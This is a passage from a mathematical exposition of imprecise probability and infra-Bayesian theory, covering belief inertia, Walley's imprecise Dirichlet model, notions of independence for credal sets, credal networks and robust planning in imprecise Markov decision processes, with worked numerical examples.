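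With a continuous range of hypotheses, this class learns more slowly than π alone. An example is a coin with an unknown chance of heads, a uniform π and ε = 0.1. After 50 heads in 100 tosses, π alone gives a posterior probability of 0.95 to the interval from about 0.40 to 0.60, and the lower probability of that interval is about 0.84. After 5,000 heads in 10,000 tosses, the 95% interval has narrowed to about 0.49 to 0.51, but its lower probability is only about 0.41. This happens because the contaminating prior can put all its weight just outside the interval, on a value that still fits the data tolerably, while π spreads most of its weight over values that the data have made very unlikely. The class still learns, since the lower probability of any fixed interval around 0.5 approaches 1, but the lower probability of an interval that shrinks at the usual rate doesn't stay high.

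Walley's 2002 method uses a large ε. According to Martin, if ε is at least 2/3, the chance of giving a true hypothesis an upper probability of α or less is at most α, for every α up to 0.5 and whatever the true value of θ. The method therefore has both a Bayesian and a frequentist justification. Martin admires the result but thinks it sacrifices too much precision, because the intervals shrink more slowly than standard ones by a logarithmic factor.

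### Belief inertia

When ε = 1, the class contains every prior, and the formulas give bounds of 0 and 1 whatever the data. The calculation for a single hypothesis shows why. If H has prior probability x and the evidence favours it by a factor of 4, its posterior probability is

4x / (1 + 3x).

As the prior x runs from 0 to 1, so does the posterior. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this problem belief inertia and traces it at least to Levi in 1980. Excluding the dogmatic priors, x = 0 and x = 1, doesn't help, because a prior of 0.0025 still leads to a posterior of only 0.01, and smaller priors lead to smaller posteriors. Stronger evidence only moves the problem to more extreme values of x.

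A class that keeps a fixed distance from 0 and 1 behaves differently. Suppose x lies between 0.01 and 0.99, and ten independent pieces of evidence each favour H by a factor of 4. The evidence multiplies the odds by about a million, so even the lowest prior, 0.01, gives a posterior above 0.9999.

Walley was not troubled by the problem. He called vacuous models "rather trivial" and thought this appropriate for so trivial a state of uncertainty. The philosopher Susanna Rinard concludes that a vacuous prior is never a legitimate state of belief. Another reply is that the update rule is at fault. Cattaneo (2014), in *Unreliable Probabilities and Statistical Learning*, compares two people who know that a coin is either fair or loaded to land on one side three times in four. One thinks it is equally likely to be fair or loaded towards heads, and the other thinks it is equally likely to be fair or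 loaded towards tails. After 77 heads in 100 tosses, the first gives heads a probability of 0.75 on the next toss and the second gives it 0.5. (Cattaneo prints 0.745 for the first, which looks like a slip.) Applied to both priors, the generalised Bayes rule gives the interval from 0.5 to 0.75, even though the first person's prior assigned the data about four million times as much probability as the second's.

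Cattaneo proposes weighting each prior by how well it predicted the data. This lets a person start from complete ignorance and still learn, but Cattaneo admits that no argument from coherence or sure loss supports the rule.

### Walley's bag of marbles

Walley (1996) considers how ignorant someone can be and still learn. His example is a bag of marbles whose colours are completely unknown, and the problem is to find the probability that the next marble drawn is red.

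Two principles seem to describe ignorance about the colours. Symmetry requires treating all the colours alike. The embedding principle requires the probability of red to stay the same however finely we divide the other colours. A uniform distribution satisfies symmetry but not embedding, since it gives red probability 1/2 if the list is "red, other" and 1/3 if it is "red, blue, green". Walley proved that only the vacuous model satisfies both principles.

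Walley's way out was near-ignorance. The probability of red on the next draw is vacuous, but beliefs about the proportions in the bag are not vacuous in every respect. His imprecise Dirichlet model achieves this with a standard family of priors. A Dirichlet prior acts like s imaginary draws in which a share t were red, so after N real draws with n reds, the probability of red is

(n + st) / (N + s).

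The model fixes s and includes every t between 0 and 1. Letting t approach each end gives the bounds

n/(N + s) and (n + s)/(N + s).

Before any draws, the lower and upper probabilities that the next draw is red are 0 and 1. With s = 2, they are 7/12 = 0.583 and 9/12 = 0.75 after 7 reds in 10 draws, and 0.699 and 0.701 after 700 reds in 1,000 draws.

Quaeghebeur explains the bounds as the effect of s additional observations of unknown colour. The lower expectation of a gamble on the next draw is N/(N + s) times its average payoff over the N real draws, plus s/(N + s) times its smallest payoff. This is ε-contamination of the observed frequencies, with ε = s/(N + s). The bettor from the earlier sections, with lower probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, could have got them by seeing a three times, b three times and c twice, and setting s = 2.

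The model's main attraction is that its predictions don't depend on how the colours are listed. *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (Bernard 2006) discusses Walley's example of six draws: blue, green, blue, blue, green, red. A Bayesian with a uniform prior over the proportions gives red a probability of 2/8 on the next draw if the list is "red, other", 2/9 if it is "red, blue, green" and 2/10 if "other" is added as a fourth colour. With s = 2, Walley's bounds are 1/8 and 3/8 for all three lists. The model also separates ignorance from balanced evidence, as with the untossed and tossed coins at the start. Before any draws, the bounds for red are 0 and 1, and after 100 draws of each of two colours they are 0.495 and 0.505.

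Learning is possible only because the model includes some assumptions about the bag. With two colours and s = 2, the model's probability that the first two marbles differ in colour is at most 1/3. If the bag held equal numbers of each colour, that probability would be 1/2, so someone who assumed nothing about the bag could not rule out 1/2. In effect, under every prior in the class the bag is likely to be somewhat lopsided, which makes the first few draws informative.

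The choice of s determines how informative the bounds are. The gap between them is s/(N + s), so it falls to one half after s draws. If s approaches 0, a single red marble makes the next one almost certain to be red. If s grows without limit, the bounds approach 0 and 1. Walley suggested a value between 1 and 2, as *Practical Robust Estimators for the Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (2009) reports, but no principle determines the exact value.

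That advice can fail for rare events. Suppose engineers expect a particular type of failure in 1% of trials, and then see 8 trials without one. With s = 2, the expected rate drops to 0.01 × 2/10 = 0.2%, even though a 1% rate would usually produce no failures in 8 trials. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) concludes that with s = 2 the estimate changes too fast when no failures have been observed, and recommends a range of values for s as well as for t.

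### When observations can be wrong

Walley's model assumes that we see each marble's colour correctly. *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues, 2009) shows that even tiny errors of observation can prevent learning from a near-ignorance prior. Let f be a continuous function of the unknown proportions, and suppose that a class of priors gives f vacuous expectations, meaning that they range from the minimum of f to its maximum. If the probability of the data varies continuously with the proportions and is strictly positive for every possible value of them, the posterior expectations of f are vacuous too.

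To have a vacuous upper expectation, the class must contain priors that concentrate more and more tightly around the points where f is highest. If the data are possible at those points, then however strong the evidence against them, some prior in the class is concentrated enough that its posterior stays near them. This is belief inertia again, although the class as a whole is not vacuous.

A medical test meets the conditions if it sometimes gives false positives and false negatives. Any sequence of results is then possible whatever proportion of people are ill, including 0 and 1. Piatti, Zaffalon and Trojani (2005), in *Limits of Learning from Imperfect Observations under Prior Ignorance*, work through a case with s = 2 and two observations of the same kind. If two people test positive and the test is perfect, the next person's probability of illness has bounds of 0.5 and 1. With any positive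 error rate, the bounds are 0 and 1. The collapse becomes visible if we follow individual priors as t, the prior probability of illness, gets smaller:

| t | Posterior, perfect test | Posterior, 1% errors each way |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.01 | 0.505 | 0.48 |
| 0.0001 | 0.500 | 0.12 |
| 0.000001 | 0.500 | 0.002 |

If the test can err, someone nearly certain that nobody is ill will attribute both positives to error. With a perfect test they can't, because two positives are impossible if nobody is ill. Walley's original model can learn for the same reason, since the data have zero probability at the extremes that would otherwise prevent learning.

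Piatti and colleagues also give exact conditions for learning with Walley's class of priors when there are finitely many kinds of observation. The lower probability of illness rises above 0 only after a result that healthy people never produce, and the upper probability falls below 1 only after a result that ill people never produce. So if a test has no false positives, one positive result raises the lower probability above 0. If the test also misses some ill people, the upper probability stays at 1 however many results are observed.

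Piatti and colleagues reject applying Walley's model to the test results themselves and correcting for errors afterwards, because this can produce impossible probabilities. Suppose that the test errs 10% of the time in each direction and ten people all test negative. With s = 2, the next result has a probability between 0 and 2/12 of being positive. If a proportion θ of people are ill, the test gives positives at the rate 0.1 + 0.8θ, and solving for θ gives a range from −0.125 to 0.083. Most people who use Walley's model ignore errors of observation and often still get useful results, which Piatti and colleagues call a paradox that needs more research.

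Part of the explanation may be that so few priors cause the problem. In an example from the 2005 paper with 35 observations and 20% errors, a graph of one symbol's posterior probability over all values of t suggests an upper bound of about 0.34. The curve actually climbs to 1, but this is visible only when the part above t = 0.99999 is enlarged. Keeping t a small distance from 0 and 1 therefore restores learning, but the cutoff then has to be justified, and the embedding principle no longer holds. These theorems are a strong argument against near-ignorance when data are noisy, but not against sets of priors in general, since the class from 0.45 to 0.55 has no difficulty with noise.

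### One prior over many credal sets

Infra-Bayesian theory usually puts the imprecision in the hypotheses rather than in the prior. A robust Bayesian uses many priors over precise hypotheses to protect against a badly chosen prior. An infra-Bayesian agent has one ordinary prior over hypotheses that are themselves credal sets, or causal laws when the agent acts. Credal hypotheses protect against nonrealizability, where no precise hypothesis on the list is true.

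A commenter on Gelb's 2025 introduction to credal sets and learnability found it odd to be cautious within each hypothesis but to average across them. Kosoy replied that this follows standard practice in reinforcement learning. Researchers there measure regret, the gap between the reward a learner gets and what it could have guaranteed by knowing the true hypothesis, and they either average it over a prior or take the worst case. Both approaches have infra-Bayesian versions, and Kosoy's papers focus on the worst case, which needs no prior. An agent could also have a credal set of priors over causal laws, and the resulting measure of regret would include the other two as special cases.

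The commenter then asked what could justify exact probabilities for hypotheses when the truth is not among them. Kosoy answered that the hypotheses probably include a coarsening of the truth, a causal law that is true but leaves out detail. One could start with a prior that favours simple hypotheses but is too hard to compute with, then replace each hypothesis with a manageable law that coarsens it, keeping the same weight.

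In the other justification, Kosoy treats the prior as a way of deciding which hypotheses the agent should learn fastest. If regret averaged over the prior is at most R, then regret under a hypothesis with weight w is at most R/w, because regret is never negative. For example, if the average is 0.01, regret is at most 0.02 under a hypothesis with weight 0.5 and at most 0.2 under one with weight 0.05. Since complex hypotheses take longer to learn, it makes sense to give them smaller weights and accept weaker guarantees. This justification is the more convincing of the two because it doesn't require the weights to be anyone's real degrees of belief.

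Pathak, another commenter, proposed keeping precise environments as the hypotheses and using a credal set of priors over them, much as a robust Bayesian would. A reply pointed out that this doesn't address nonrealizability, and Pathak agreed. Every prior in the set still gives probability 1 to a list of environments that doesn't include the real one.

The infra-Bayesian arrangement avoids belief inertia between hypotheses. Suppose a medical test is wrong 10% of the time for both sick and healthy people, and there are two hypotheses about how common the illness is. Under hypothesis A, each person's chance of illness is between 0 and 0.1, and may vary from person to person. Under B, it is between 0.5 and 0.6. A positive result has a probability between 0.10 and 0.18 under A, and between 0.50 and 0.58 under B. Suppose the first of ten people tests positive and the rest test negative. This sequence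 has a probability of at least 0.1 × 0.82⁹ = 0.0168 under A and at most 0.58 × 0.5⁹ = 0.0011 under B. The infra-Bayesian update multiplies each hypothesis's weight by a number P between its lower and upper probabilities for the data, so the ratio of A's weight to B's grows by a factor of at least 14. If they started with equal weights, A now has at least 0.93 of the total.

Errors are as common as in the case where near-ignorance failed, and every sequence of results is still possible. But the theorem of Piatti and colleagues applies only to a class containing priors arbitrarily close to certainty in B, and a single prior with half its weight on each hypothesis does not meet that condition. The update also uses the evidence that, according to Cattaneo, the generalised Bayes rule discards, since P gives more weight to hypotheses that predicted the data well.

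The tests so far have changed nothing within each hypothesis. Under A, the next person's chance of illness is still between 0 and 0.1, and a million more tests would not narrow that range, because A deliberately allows the chance to vary from person to person without any pattern. To learn a pattern, the agent needs another hypothesis that describes it.

Overlapping hypotheses are harder to separate. Suppose a hypothesis C allows each person's chance of illness to be anything from 0 to 1. Its lower probability for the ten results is 0.1¹⁰ and its upper probability is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, while A's are 0.017 and 0.070. Where P falls within each range depends on what the agent's plan would have earned had the results been different. The same data can therefore raise C's weight relative to A's under one plan and lower it under another, so the weights reflect the plan as well as the evidence.

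The single prior also doesn't represent the ignorance that Walley wanted to capture. Splitting A into two narrower hypotheses may change the total weight on low rates of illness, much as splitting "other" into blue and green changes the probability that a uniform prior gives to red. An agent could avoid choosing weights by using every prior over the hypotheses, but data would then leave its beliefs about which hypothesis is true unchanged, as with any other vacuous beliefs. It could still learn in a practical sense by choosing, before seeing any data, a policy whose regret is small under every hypothesis.

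## Combining beliefs about several variables

An agent may know something about two quantities separately and then need to bet on both at once. In ordinary probability, the simplest case is independence, which can be defined in two ways. Either the joint probabilities are products of the separate ones, or learning one quantity leaves the probabilities of the other unchanged. These definitions are equivalent in ordinary probability, apart from some trouble with events of probability zero, but not for credal sets, so an agent has to choose a definition of independence before it can compute a joint lower expectation.

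### Two bent coins

Suppose two bent coins, X and Y, each land heads with a probability between 0.4 and 0.5, and someone offers a bet that they will match. The numbers come from an example of Walley's, which *Independent Natural Extension* (de Cooman, Miranda and Zaffalon) uses to compare the possible meanings of independence.

Strong independence extends the definition by products. Pick any allowed distribution for X and any for Y, multiply them, and let the joint credal set contain all such products and their mixtures. Its corners are the first four rows of this table, where HT means heads on X and tails on Y:

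| Corner | HH | HT | TH | TT | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| both 0.5 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0.5 |
| X 0.4, Y 0.5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 3/10 | 3/10 | 0.5 |
| X 0.5, Y 0.4 | 1/5 | 3/10 | 1/5 | 3/10 | 0.5 |
| both 0.4 | 4/25 | 6/25 | 6/25 | 9/25 | 0.52 |
| not a product | 2/11 | 3/11 | 3/11 | 3/11 | 0.455 |
| not a product | 2/9 | 2/9 | 2/9 | 3/9 | 0.556 |

A mixture of product distributions is usually not a product distribution, as the first section showed, so strong independence requires only the corners of the credal set to factorise. Under strong independence, the probability that the coins match is between 0.5 and 0.52.

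Defining independence by learning gives a different joint set. X is epistemically irrelevant to Y if observing X leaves the credal set for Y unchanged. If each is irrelevant to the other, they are epistemically independent. The largest joint set with this property is the independent natural extension, which has all six corners in the table. In the fifth row, the probability of heads on Y is 0.4 if X lands heads and 0.5 if X lands tails. The coins are slightly correlated, but an observer who knows only the range from 0.4 to 0.5 has the same range for Y after either result.

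The lower probability of a match can be found by hand. Given either result on one coin, the other must land heads with a probability between 0.4 and 0.5. Writing HH and so on for the joint probabilities, this gives

HH ≥ (2/3)HT, HH ≥ (2/3)TH, TT ≥ HT and TT ≥ TH.

Averaging the inequalities in pairs gives HH ≥ (HT + TH)/3 and TT ≥ (HT + TH)/2. Adding these shows that a match is at least 5/6 as probable as a mismatch, so its probability is at least 5/11. The fifth row attains this bound. A similar argument gives 5/9 as the upper probability.

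Which set is right depends on where the imprecision comes from. If each coin has a fixed but unknown bias, and nothing connects the tosses, the true joint distribution is a product and strong independence is correct. De Cooman and colleagues object that an expert often makes a weaker claim, that learning about one variable would not change their opinion of the other. Assuming a true product distribution would then lead to conclusions that the expert never endorsed.

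Miranda describes a case that strong independence doesn't fit either. Two urns each hold one red ball, one green ball and a third ball that is red or green, with the same unknown colour in both urns. The credal set has two corners, one for each colour, and both are products. But the set leaves out the product in which the first urn has the extra green ball and the second has the extra red one. Assuming strong independence would therefore give "red from the first, green from the second" a lower probability of 1/9, although both possible compositions give it 2/9. (Miranda prints 4/9, apparently by mistake.) Miranda calls the weaker condition "independence in the selection": every corner is a product, but some products may be missing.

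The difference between strong and epistemic independence also disappears in simple cases. De Cooman and colleagues prove that the strong product and the independent natural extension agree whenever one of the two beliefs is a single distribution or is vacuous. The two differ for the coins because both beliefs lie between these extremes.

### The infra-Bayesian products

Kosoy and Appel define several ways of combining infradistributions, and for credal sets each has an older counterpart.

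The semidirect product starts with a belief about X and, for each value x, a belief about Y. It evaluates a gamble f in two steps:

L(f) = L_X( L_Y(f | x) ).

For each x, the inner step takes the lower expectation of f over Y. This gives a gamble on X alone, and the outer step takes the lower expectation of that gamble. Walley calls this two-step procedure marginal extension. It is the imprecise version of the law of total expectation, and planning over time is based on applying it repeatedly. For a bet that the coins match, the inner step gives 0.4 if X lands heads and 0.5 if it lands tails. The worst case for X is a probability of 0.5 for heads, so the bet's lower expectation is 0.45.

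In this calculation, the credal set for Y was the same after either result of X, so X was irrelevant to Y. The calculation did not assume that Y was irrelevant to X, and it isn't. Seeing tails on Y widens the range for the probability of heads on X from 0.4–0.5 to 5/14–6/11, or about 0.36–0.55. One can picture an adversary who may look at X before setting the bias of Y.

The order can matter a great deal, as two examples from the section on updating show. Each combined a fair coin X with an unknown Y. The boxing example corresponds to putting X first. Y can then depend on how X landed, so a match can have any probability from 0 to 1. The dilation example corresponds to putting Y first. X is then fair whatever Y shows, so a match has probability 1/2.

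The free product constrains only the marginals, so it contains every joint distribution that gives X a distribution from one credal set and Y a distribution from the other. This is the natural way to combine two partial hypotheses about different parts of an environment when nothing is known about the connection between them. The bent coins could be glued together so that they always match or always differ, so the bounds on the probability that they match are 0 and 1.

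Kosoy and Appel's third product, which they call independent, requires the conditional distributions of X given Y and of Y given X to stay inside the original sets. With finitely many outcomes, it is the same as the older independent natural extension. There, a bettor who accepts a bet on X also accepts a version that is called off unless Y has a particular value, and likewise with X and Y exchanged. The natural extension then takes the minimum expected value over the joint distributions that give all these conditional bets an expected value of at least 0. These are exactly the joint distributions whose conditionals stay inside the original sets.

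| Older name | Infra-Bayesian name | Probability of a match |
|---|---|---|
| strong product | none of these three | 0.5 to 0.52 |
| independent natural extension | independent product | 0.455 to 0.556 |
| marginal extension, X first | semidirect product | 0.45 to 0.56 |
| all joints with the given marginals | free product | 0 to 1 |

Each set in the table contains the one above it. The symbols are easy to confuse. De Cooman and colleagues write × for the strong product and ⊗ for the independent natural extension. Later infra-Bayesian work uses × for the independent product and ⊗ for the free product. An earlier infra-Bayesian post used × for a semidirect product in which the belief about Y doesn't depend on x.

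All four sets give the same lower expectation for a sum of one gamble on X and another on Y. The sum's expected value depends only on the marginals, so its lower expectation is the sum of the two gambles' lower expectations.

Irrelevance in one direction is enough for a law of large numbers. De Cooman and Miranda, in *Forward Irrelevance*, study sequences in which earlier variables are irrelevant to later ones, and the law holds for these sequences. Suppose we toss n bent coins like X and Y, and assume only that past tosses never change the range for the next one's probability of heads. For any ε > 0, the proportion of heads then lies between 0.4 − ε and 0.5 + ε with a lower probability of at least 1 − 2exp(−nε²/4). With 10,000 tosses and ε = 0.05, this bound is about 0.996. The proportion need not settle to a single number, because the bias may keep changing within its range.

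### When lower expectations multiply

Expected values of independent quantities multiply. Kosoy and Appel state the same rule for the independent product of two crisp infradistributions. If f depends only on X and g only on Y, then

L(fg) = L(f)L(g).

The rule L(fg) = L(f)L(g) holds if payoffs are restricted to between 0 and 1, but it can fail if they may be any real number. Let f be the constant −1, and let g pay 1 if Y lands heads and 0 otherwise, with lower expectation L(g) = 0.4 and upper expectation U(g) = 0.5. Then fg = −g, so L(fg) = −U(g) = −0.5, but L(f)L(g) = −1 × 0.4 = −0.4.

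The proof shows what is missing. For any joint distribution p in the set,

E_p(fg) = Σ p(x) f(x) E_p(g | x).

Each conditional expectation of g is at least L(g). If f is never negative, we can replace them all with L(g) without increasing the sum, so E_p(fg) ≥ L(g)E_p(f). The right-hand side is smallest when E_p(f) is as low as possible if L(g) is positive, and as high as possible if L(g) is negative. A product distribution attains this bound. The correct rule for f ≥ 0 is therefore

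L(fg) = L(f)L(g) if L(g) ≥ 0, and U(f)L(g) if L(g) < 0.

De Cooman and colleagues prove this for any finite number of variables, provided that all factors but one are nonnegative. De Bock points out that this condition is unnecessary for a product of two precise distributions.

The rule can fail when f and g take negative values, even if both lower expectations are nonnegative. Let f equal 1 for tails on X and −1 for heads, and define g the same way for Y. Each has a lower expectation of 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. Their product is 1 if the coins match and −1 if they don't, so its lower expectation is 5/11 − 6/11 = −1/11. The strong product, by contrast, gives 0 here. Readers of infra-Bayesian papers can rely on the rule when rewards lie between 0 and 1, but they need to check the signs if they write losses as negative rewards.

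The multiplication rule also helps when lower probabilities are zero. Suppose that someone knows only that the two coins will match. The belief about each coin is vacuous, so each result has a lower probability of 0. Walley's coherence condition then constrains conditional beliefs so little that this joint set counts as epistemically independent, although heads on X makes heads on Y certain. De Cooman and colleagues consider requiring the multiplication rule too. If f pays 2 for heads on X and 1 for tails, and g pays 1 for heads on Y and 2 for tails, then fg always pays 2. So L(fg) = 2 but L(f)L(g) = 1, and the rule excludes the set.

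The infra-Bayesian independent product never produces this set, because it keeps every joint distribution that meets its conditions. If p gives X = x probability 0, the condition on Y given x holds automatically. The product of two vacuous beliefs is vacuous. With infinitely many values, the definitions need more care because every single value may have probability zero. De Bock distinguishes learning the exact value of X from learning that it lies in some set. Requiring irrelevance for sets of values gives stronger multiplication results than requiring it for single values.

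### Credal networks

Nobody can list a joint credal set over many variables directly. A Bayesian network describes a single joint distribution with a graph. Each variable is a node with arrows from its parents, and a table gives its probabilities for each combination of the parents' values. A variable is independent, given its parents, of everything that isn't downstream of it, so the joint probability is the product of the table entries. A credal network has the same structure, but each row of a table is a credal set.

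For example, a machine is faulty with probability between 0.1 and 0.2. Its alarm sounds with probability between 0.8 and 0.9 if there is a fault, and between 0.1 and 0.2 if there isn't. The network has one arrow, from fault to alarm. If the alarm sounds, how probable is a fault?

Consider buying a bet on a fault for μ, with the deal lapsing if the alarm stays silent. If p is the probability of a fault, and a and b are the probabilities of an alarm with and without one, the deal is worth

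pa(1 − μ) − (1 − p)bμ.

For any μ between 0 and 1, the worst case has the lowest a and the highest b, and then the lowest p. Setting 0.1 × 0.8(1 − μ) − 0.9 × 0.2μ to 0 gives the lower probability, μ = 0.08/0.26, or about 0.31. The opposite choices give an upper probability of 0.18/0.26, or about 0.69. This calculation applies the generalised Bayes rule to a marginal extension. The graph has only two nodes, which are connected, so it encodes no independence and the strong and epistemic versions agree.

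They can disagree in larger networks. Mauá, de Campos and colleagues (2013), in *On the Complexity of Strong and Epistemic Credal Networks*, give an example with four variables, each 0 or 1. A state A has an arrow to a later state B and another to a reading S, and B has an arrow to a reading R. All the tables are precise except R's:

- A is 0 with probability 3/4.
- B and S are each 0 with probability 3/4 if A is 0, and 1/4 if A is 1.
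- R is 0 with a probability between 1/4 and 1/2 if B is 0, and between 1/2 and 3/4 if B is 1.

R turns out to be 0, and the query is the probability that S is 0. Multiplying the precise tables and adding over A gives a probability of 28/64 that B and S are both 0, and 12/64 for each other combination. Under strong independence, R's probabilities can depend only on B. The worst choice is 1/4 when B is 0 and 3/4 when B is 1, which gives

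(28 × 1/4 + 12 × 3/4) / (40 × 1/4 + 24 × 3/4) = 16/28 = 4/7.

Under epistemic irrelevance, R's probabilities may also vary with S within the stated bounds. The worst case uses the lower bounds when S is 0 and the upper bounds when S is 1. S = 0 and S = 1 then have weights of 13 and 15, so the lower probability falls to 13/28. A maximin agent would therefore refuse an even-odds bet on S = 0 that it would accept under strong independence.

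### How hard the queries are

A strong credal network is a collection of Bayesian networks, one for each choice of a corner in every row of every table. With 30 rows of two corners each, there are about a billion. This table gives the difficulty of finding an exact lower expectation, as Mauá and colleagues report it:

| Network | Strong independence | Epistemic irrelevance |
|---|---|---|
| chain of hidden states, predicting the last from earlier readings | polynomial | polynomial |
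| tree (at most one parent per node) | NP-hard | polynomial |
| at most one path between any two nodes | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| any graph | NP^PP-hard | NP^PP-hard |

"Polynomial" means that the running time grows no faster than some power of the problem's size. Researchers widely believe that NP-hard problems can't be solved in polynomial time. NP^PP is harder still. Roughly, one has to search for the right corners, and checking each candidate means solving a general Bayesian network, which is already a hard counting problem. In *On the Complexity of Propositional and Relational Credal Networks*, Cozman and Mauá list queries as PP-complete in Bayesian networks and NP^PP-complete in strong credal networks.

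If every variable has only two values, an older algorithm performs inference in polynomial time on strong networks with at most one path between any two nodes. Mauá, de Campos and colleagues (2014) show in *Probabilistic Inference in Credal Networks* that inference becomes NP-hard, even in a tree, when just one variable has three values.

Epistemic irrelevance makes trees easier because it removes a constraint. In a strong network, a choice of corner for R has to serve every value of S at once, so choices in one branch interact with those in another. Under epistemic irrelevance, the worst case can be chosen separately in each situation. *Epistemic irrelevance in credal nets* (2010) uses this in an exact algorithm for trees, which works from the leaves to the root:

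1. For each value of a node, summarise each branch below it by a lower expectation.
2. Combine the branches with the independent natural extension, since they are epistemically independent given the node.
3. Combine the result with the node's own table by marginal extension, and pass it up to the parent.

The running time is proportional to the size of the tree, as for a Bayesian network.

This success doesn't extend to general graphs. A standard method for Bayesian networks groups the variables into clusters that form a tree, which usually means reversing some arrows. Reversal is harmless when independence is symmetric, but under epistemic irrelevance X can be irrelevant to Y without Y being irrelevant to X. De Cooman and colleagues therefore doubt that their trees can be used for other epistemic networks. *Credal Networks under Epistemic Irrelevance* (2017) adds that epistemic networks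 have received much less attention than strong ones and have very few algorithms.

On a tree, though, the epistemic calculation is useful even to someone who believes in strong independence. The strong set lies inside the epistemic one, so the epistemic lower expectation is also a lower bound on the strong one, and it takes far less time to compute. It is more cautious, however, and the bet on S shows that the extra caution can change a decision.

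## Planning over time with imprecise transition probabilities

The algorithm for epistemic trees works backwards from the leaves to the root. An agent can treat a process that unfolds over time the same way, with the last step as the leaves. If each step is combined with the next by marginal extension, the agent can find lower expectations and good plans by working backwards from the last step.

### Imprecise Markov chains

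A Markov chain is a system that moves at random between states, where the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. In an imprecise Markov chain, each state x has a credal set Q(x) of probability distributions over the next state. Suppose a machine is either working (state 0) or broken (state 1). A working machine is broken the next day with probability between 0.1 and 0.3, and a broken machine is still broken the next day with probability between 0.6 and 0.8.

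De Cooman, Hermans and Quaeghebeur (2008), in *Imprecise Markov chains and their limit behaviour*, let the distribution chosen from Q(x) depend on everything that has happened so far. Each way of choosing gives an ordinary probability tree, and the lower expectation of a gamble is its smallest expected value over all these trees. Comparing the trees one by one takes time that grows exponentially with the number of steps. The lower transition operator T avoids the comparison. For a gamble h on the next state,

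(Th)(x) = min over q in Q(x) of E_q(h).

Th is a gamble on the current state, so we can apply T again. Applying it n times gives the lower expectation of h after n steps, and the computation grows only linearly with n.

Let h pay 1 if the machine is broken, so h = (0, 1) and Th = (0.1, 0.6). If the machine is broken tomorrow with probability p, the expected value of Th is 0.1(1 − p) + 0.6p = 0.1 + 0.5p, which is smallest when p is smallest. This gives 0.15 for a working machine and 0.4 for a broken one. Continuing in this way, and using maxima for the upper probabilities, gives these bounds on the probability that the machine is broken:

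| Days ahead | Working today | Broken today |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.15 to 0.45 | 0.4 to 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.175 to 0.525 | 0.3 to 0.65 |
| long run | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.2 to 0.6 |

The long-run bounds are 0.2 and 0.6, the solutions of x = 0.1 + 0.5x and x = 0.3 + 0.5x. The probability may never settle on one value between these bounds, because the daily transition probabilities may keep changing.

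The calculation started with a bet on an event, but after one step it produced the gamble (0.1, 0.6), which is not a bet on any event. This is one reason to work with lower expectations. Damjan Škulj had earlier worked forwards, computing each day's credal set from the one before. De Cooman and colleagues point out that even if every one-step model is 2-monotone, the model for a later day may not be, so Choquet integrals for that day can give bounds that are too wide. Working backwards needs only the one-step models, and the integrals are exact for those if they are 2-monotone.

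### When the starting state stops mattering

In the machine example, the gap between the two starting states halves every day. De Cooman and colleagues prove that the starting state eventually stops mattering in any finite chain that is regularly absorbing. Let R be the set of states that have a positive upper probability, from every starting state, at every sufficiently distant time. The chain is regularly absorbing if:

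1. R is not empty.
2. From every state outside R, the lower probability of being in R after some number of steps is positive.

As n grows, the lower expectation of any gamble on the state n steps ahead then converges to a limit that doesn't depend on the initial beliefs. The limiting lower expectation is the only one that a further step leaves unchanged.

For the machine, R contains both states. Suppose instead that nobody can repair it and a working machine breaks with a probability between 0 and 0.3. R then contains only the broken state. A working machine may never break, so the second condition fails and the starting state always matters. Any positive lower bound on the probability of breaking would restore convergence.

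Earlier theorems needed stronger conditions. Škulj required every transition to have a positive lower probability after some number of steps. Darald Hartfiel's condition is weaker, but it still excludes the vacuous chain, in which any state may follow any state, because one of that chain's transition tables keeps every state fixed. The chain nevertheless converges immediately to complete ignorance. *Sensitivity analysis for finite Markov chains in discrete time* (2014) requires that, for some n, every state has a positive upper probability of following every other state after n steps, which is simpler to check.

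An imprecise Markov chain can converge by losing all information about its state. A chain that alternates between two states with certainty never converges. If we mix each step with 10% complete ignorance, the lower probability that the chain is in the state predicted by alternation after n steps is 0.9ⁿ. This goes to 0, so the limit is vacuous.

Kosoy and Appel prove a fixed-point theorem for infra-Markov chains whose credal sets are crisp. It requires a number c < 1 such that the credal sets following any two states are at most c times as far apart as the states. The distance between two sets is the Hausdorff distance, the furthest that any member of either set is from the nearest member of the other. If the machine's two states are at distance 1, the intervals from 0.1 to 0.3 and from 0.6 to 0.8 are 0.5 apart, so c = 0.5, which is the factor by which the gap shrinks each day. The vacuous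 chain has c = 0 because the same credal set follows every state.

Under this condition, exactly one stationary credal set exists, and repeated steps converge to it from any starting point. The theorem also applies to some infinite state spaces, such as the natural numbers, which de Cooman and colleagues don't cover. On a finite space, it applies to every regularly absorbing chain if we treat a long enough block of steps as a single step, because the credal sets from different starting states eventually become arbitrarily close. The older condition is easier to check by hand, since it depends only on which probability bounds are zero.

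### The robust Bellman equation

In a Markov decision process (MDP), an agent sees the state s, chooses an action a, receives a reward R(s, a) and moves to a random next state. A robust MDP has a credal set K(s, a) for the next state. In 2005 Garud Iyengar, and separately Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, showed how to maximise the worst-case total reward in such a process. If a reward loses value by a factor γ < 1 with each step of delay, the value V(s) of being in state s satisfies the robust Bellman equation:

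V(s) = max over a of { R(s, a) + γ · min over p in K(s, a) of E_p(V) }.

The inner minimum is a lower transition operator for the action a. To solve the equation, start with any guess for V and apply the right-hand side repeatedly. A lower expectation can't increase the difference between two guesses, so each round multiplies the difference by at most γ, and all guesses converge to the same solution. This argument needs crisp infradistributions or something close to them. An infradistribution with a mass of 2 could double the difference, so with γ = 0.9 a round could multiply it by 1.8.

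A post on infra-Bayesian planning, *crisp supra decision processes*, has an example about a population of Sumatran tigers. Each year a conservation group either protects the tigers from poachers or does nothing. With protection, the probability of extinction that year is 0.06. Without it, the probability is between 0.08 and 0.2, depending on how well connected the tigers' habitats are. To complete the example, suppose that each year that begins with tigers alive gives a reward of 1, protection reduces that year's reward by 0.3, extinction is permanent, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

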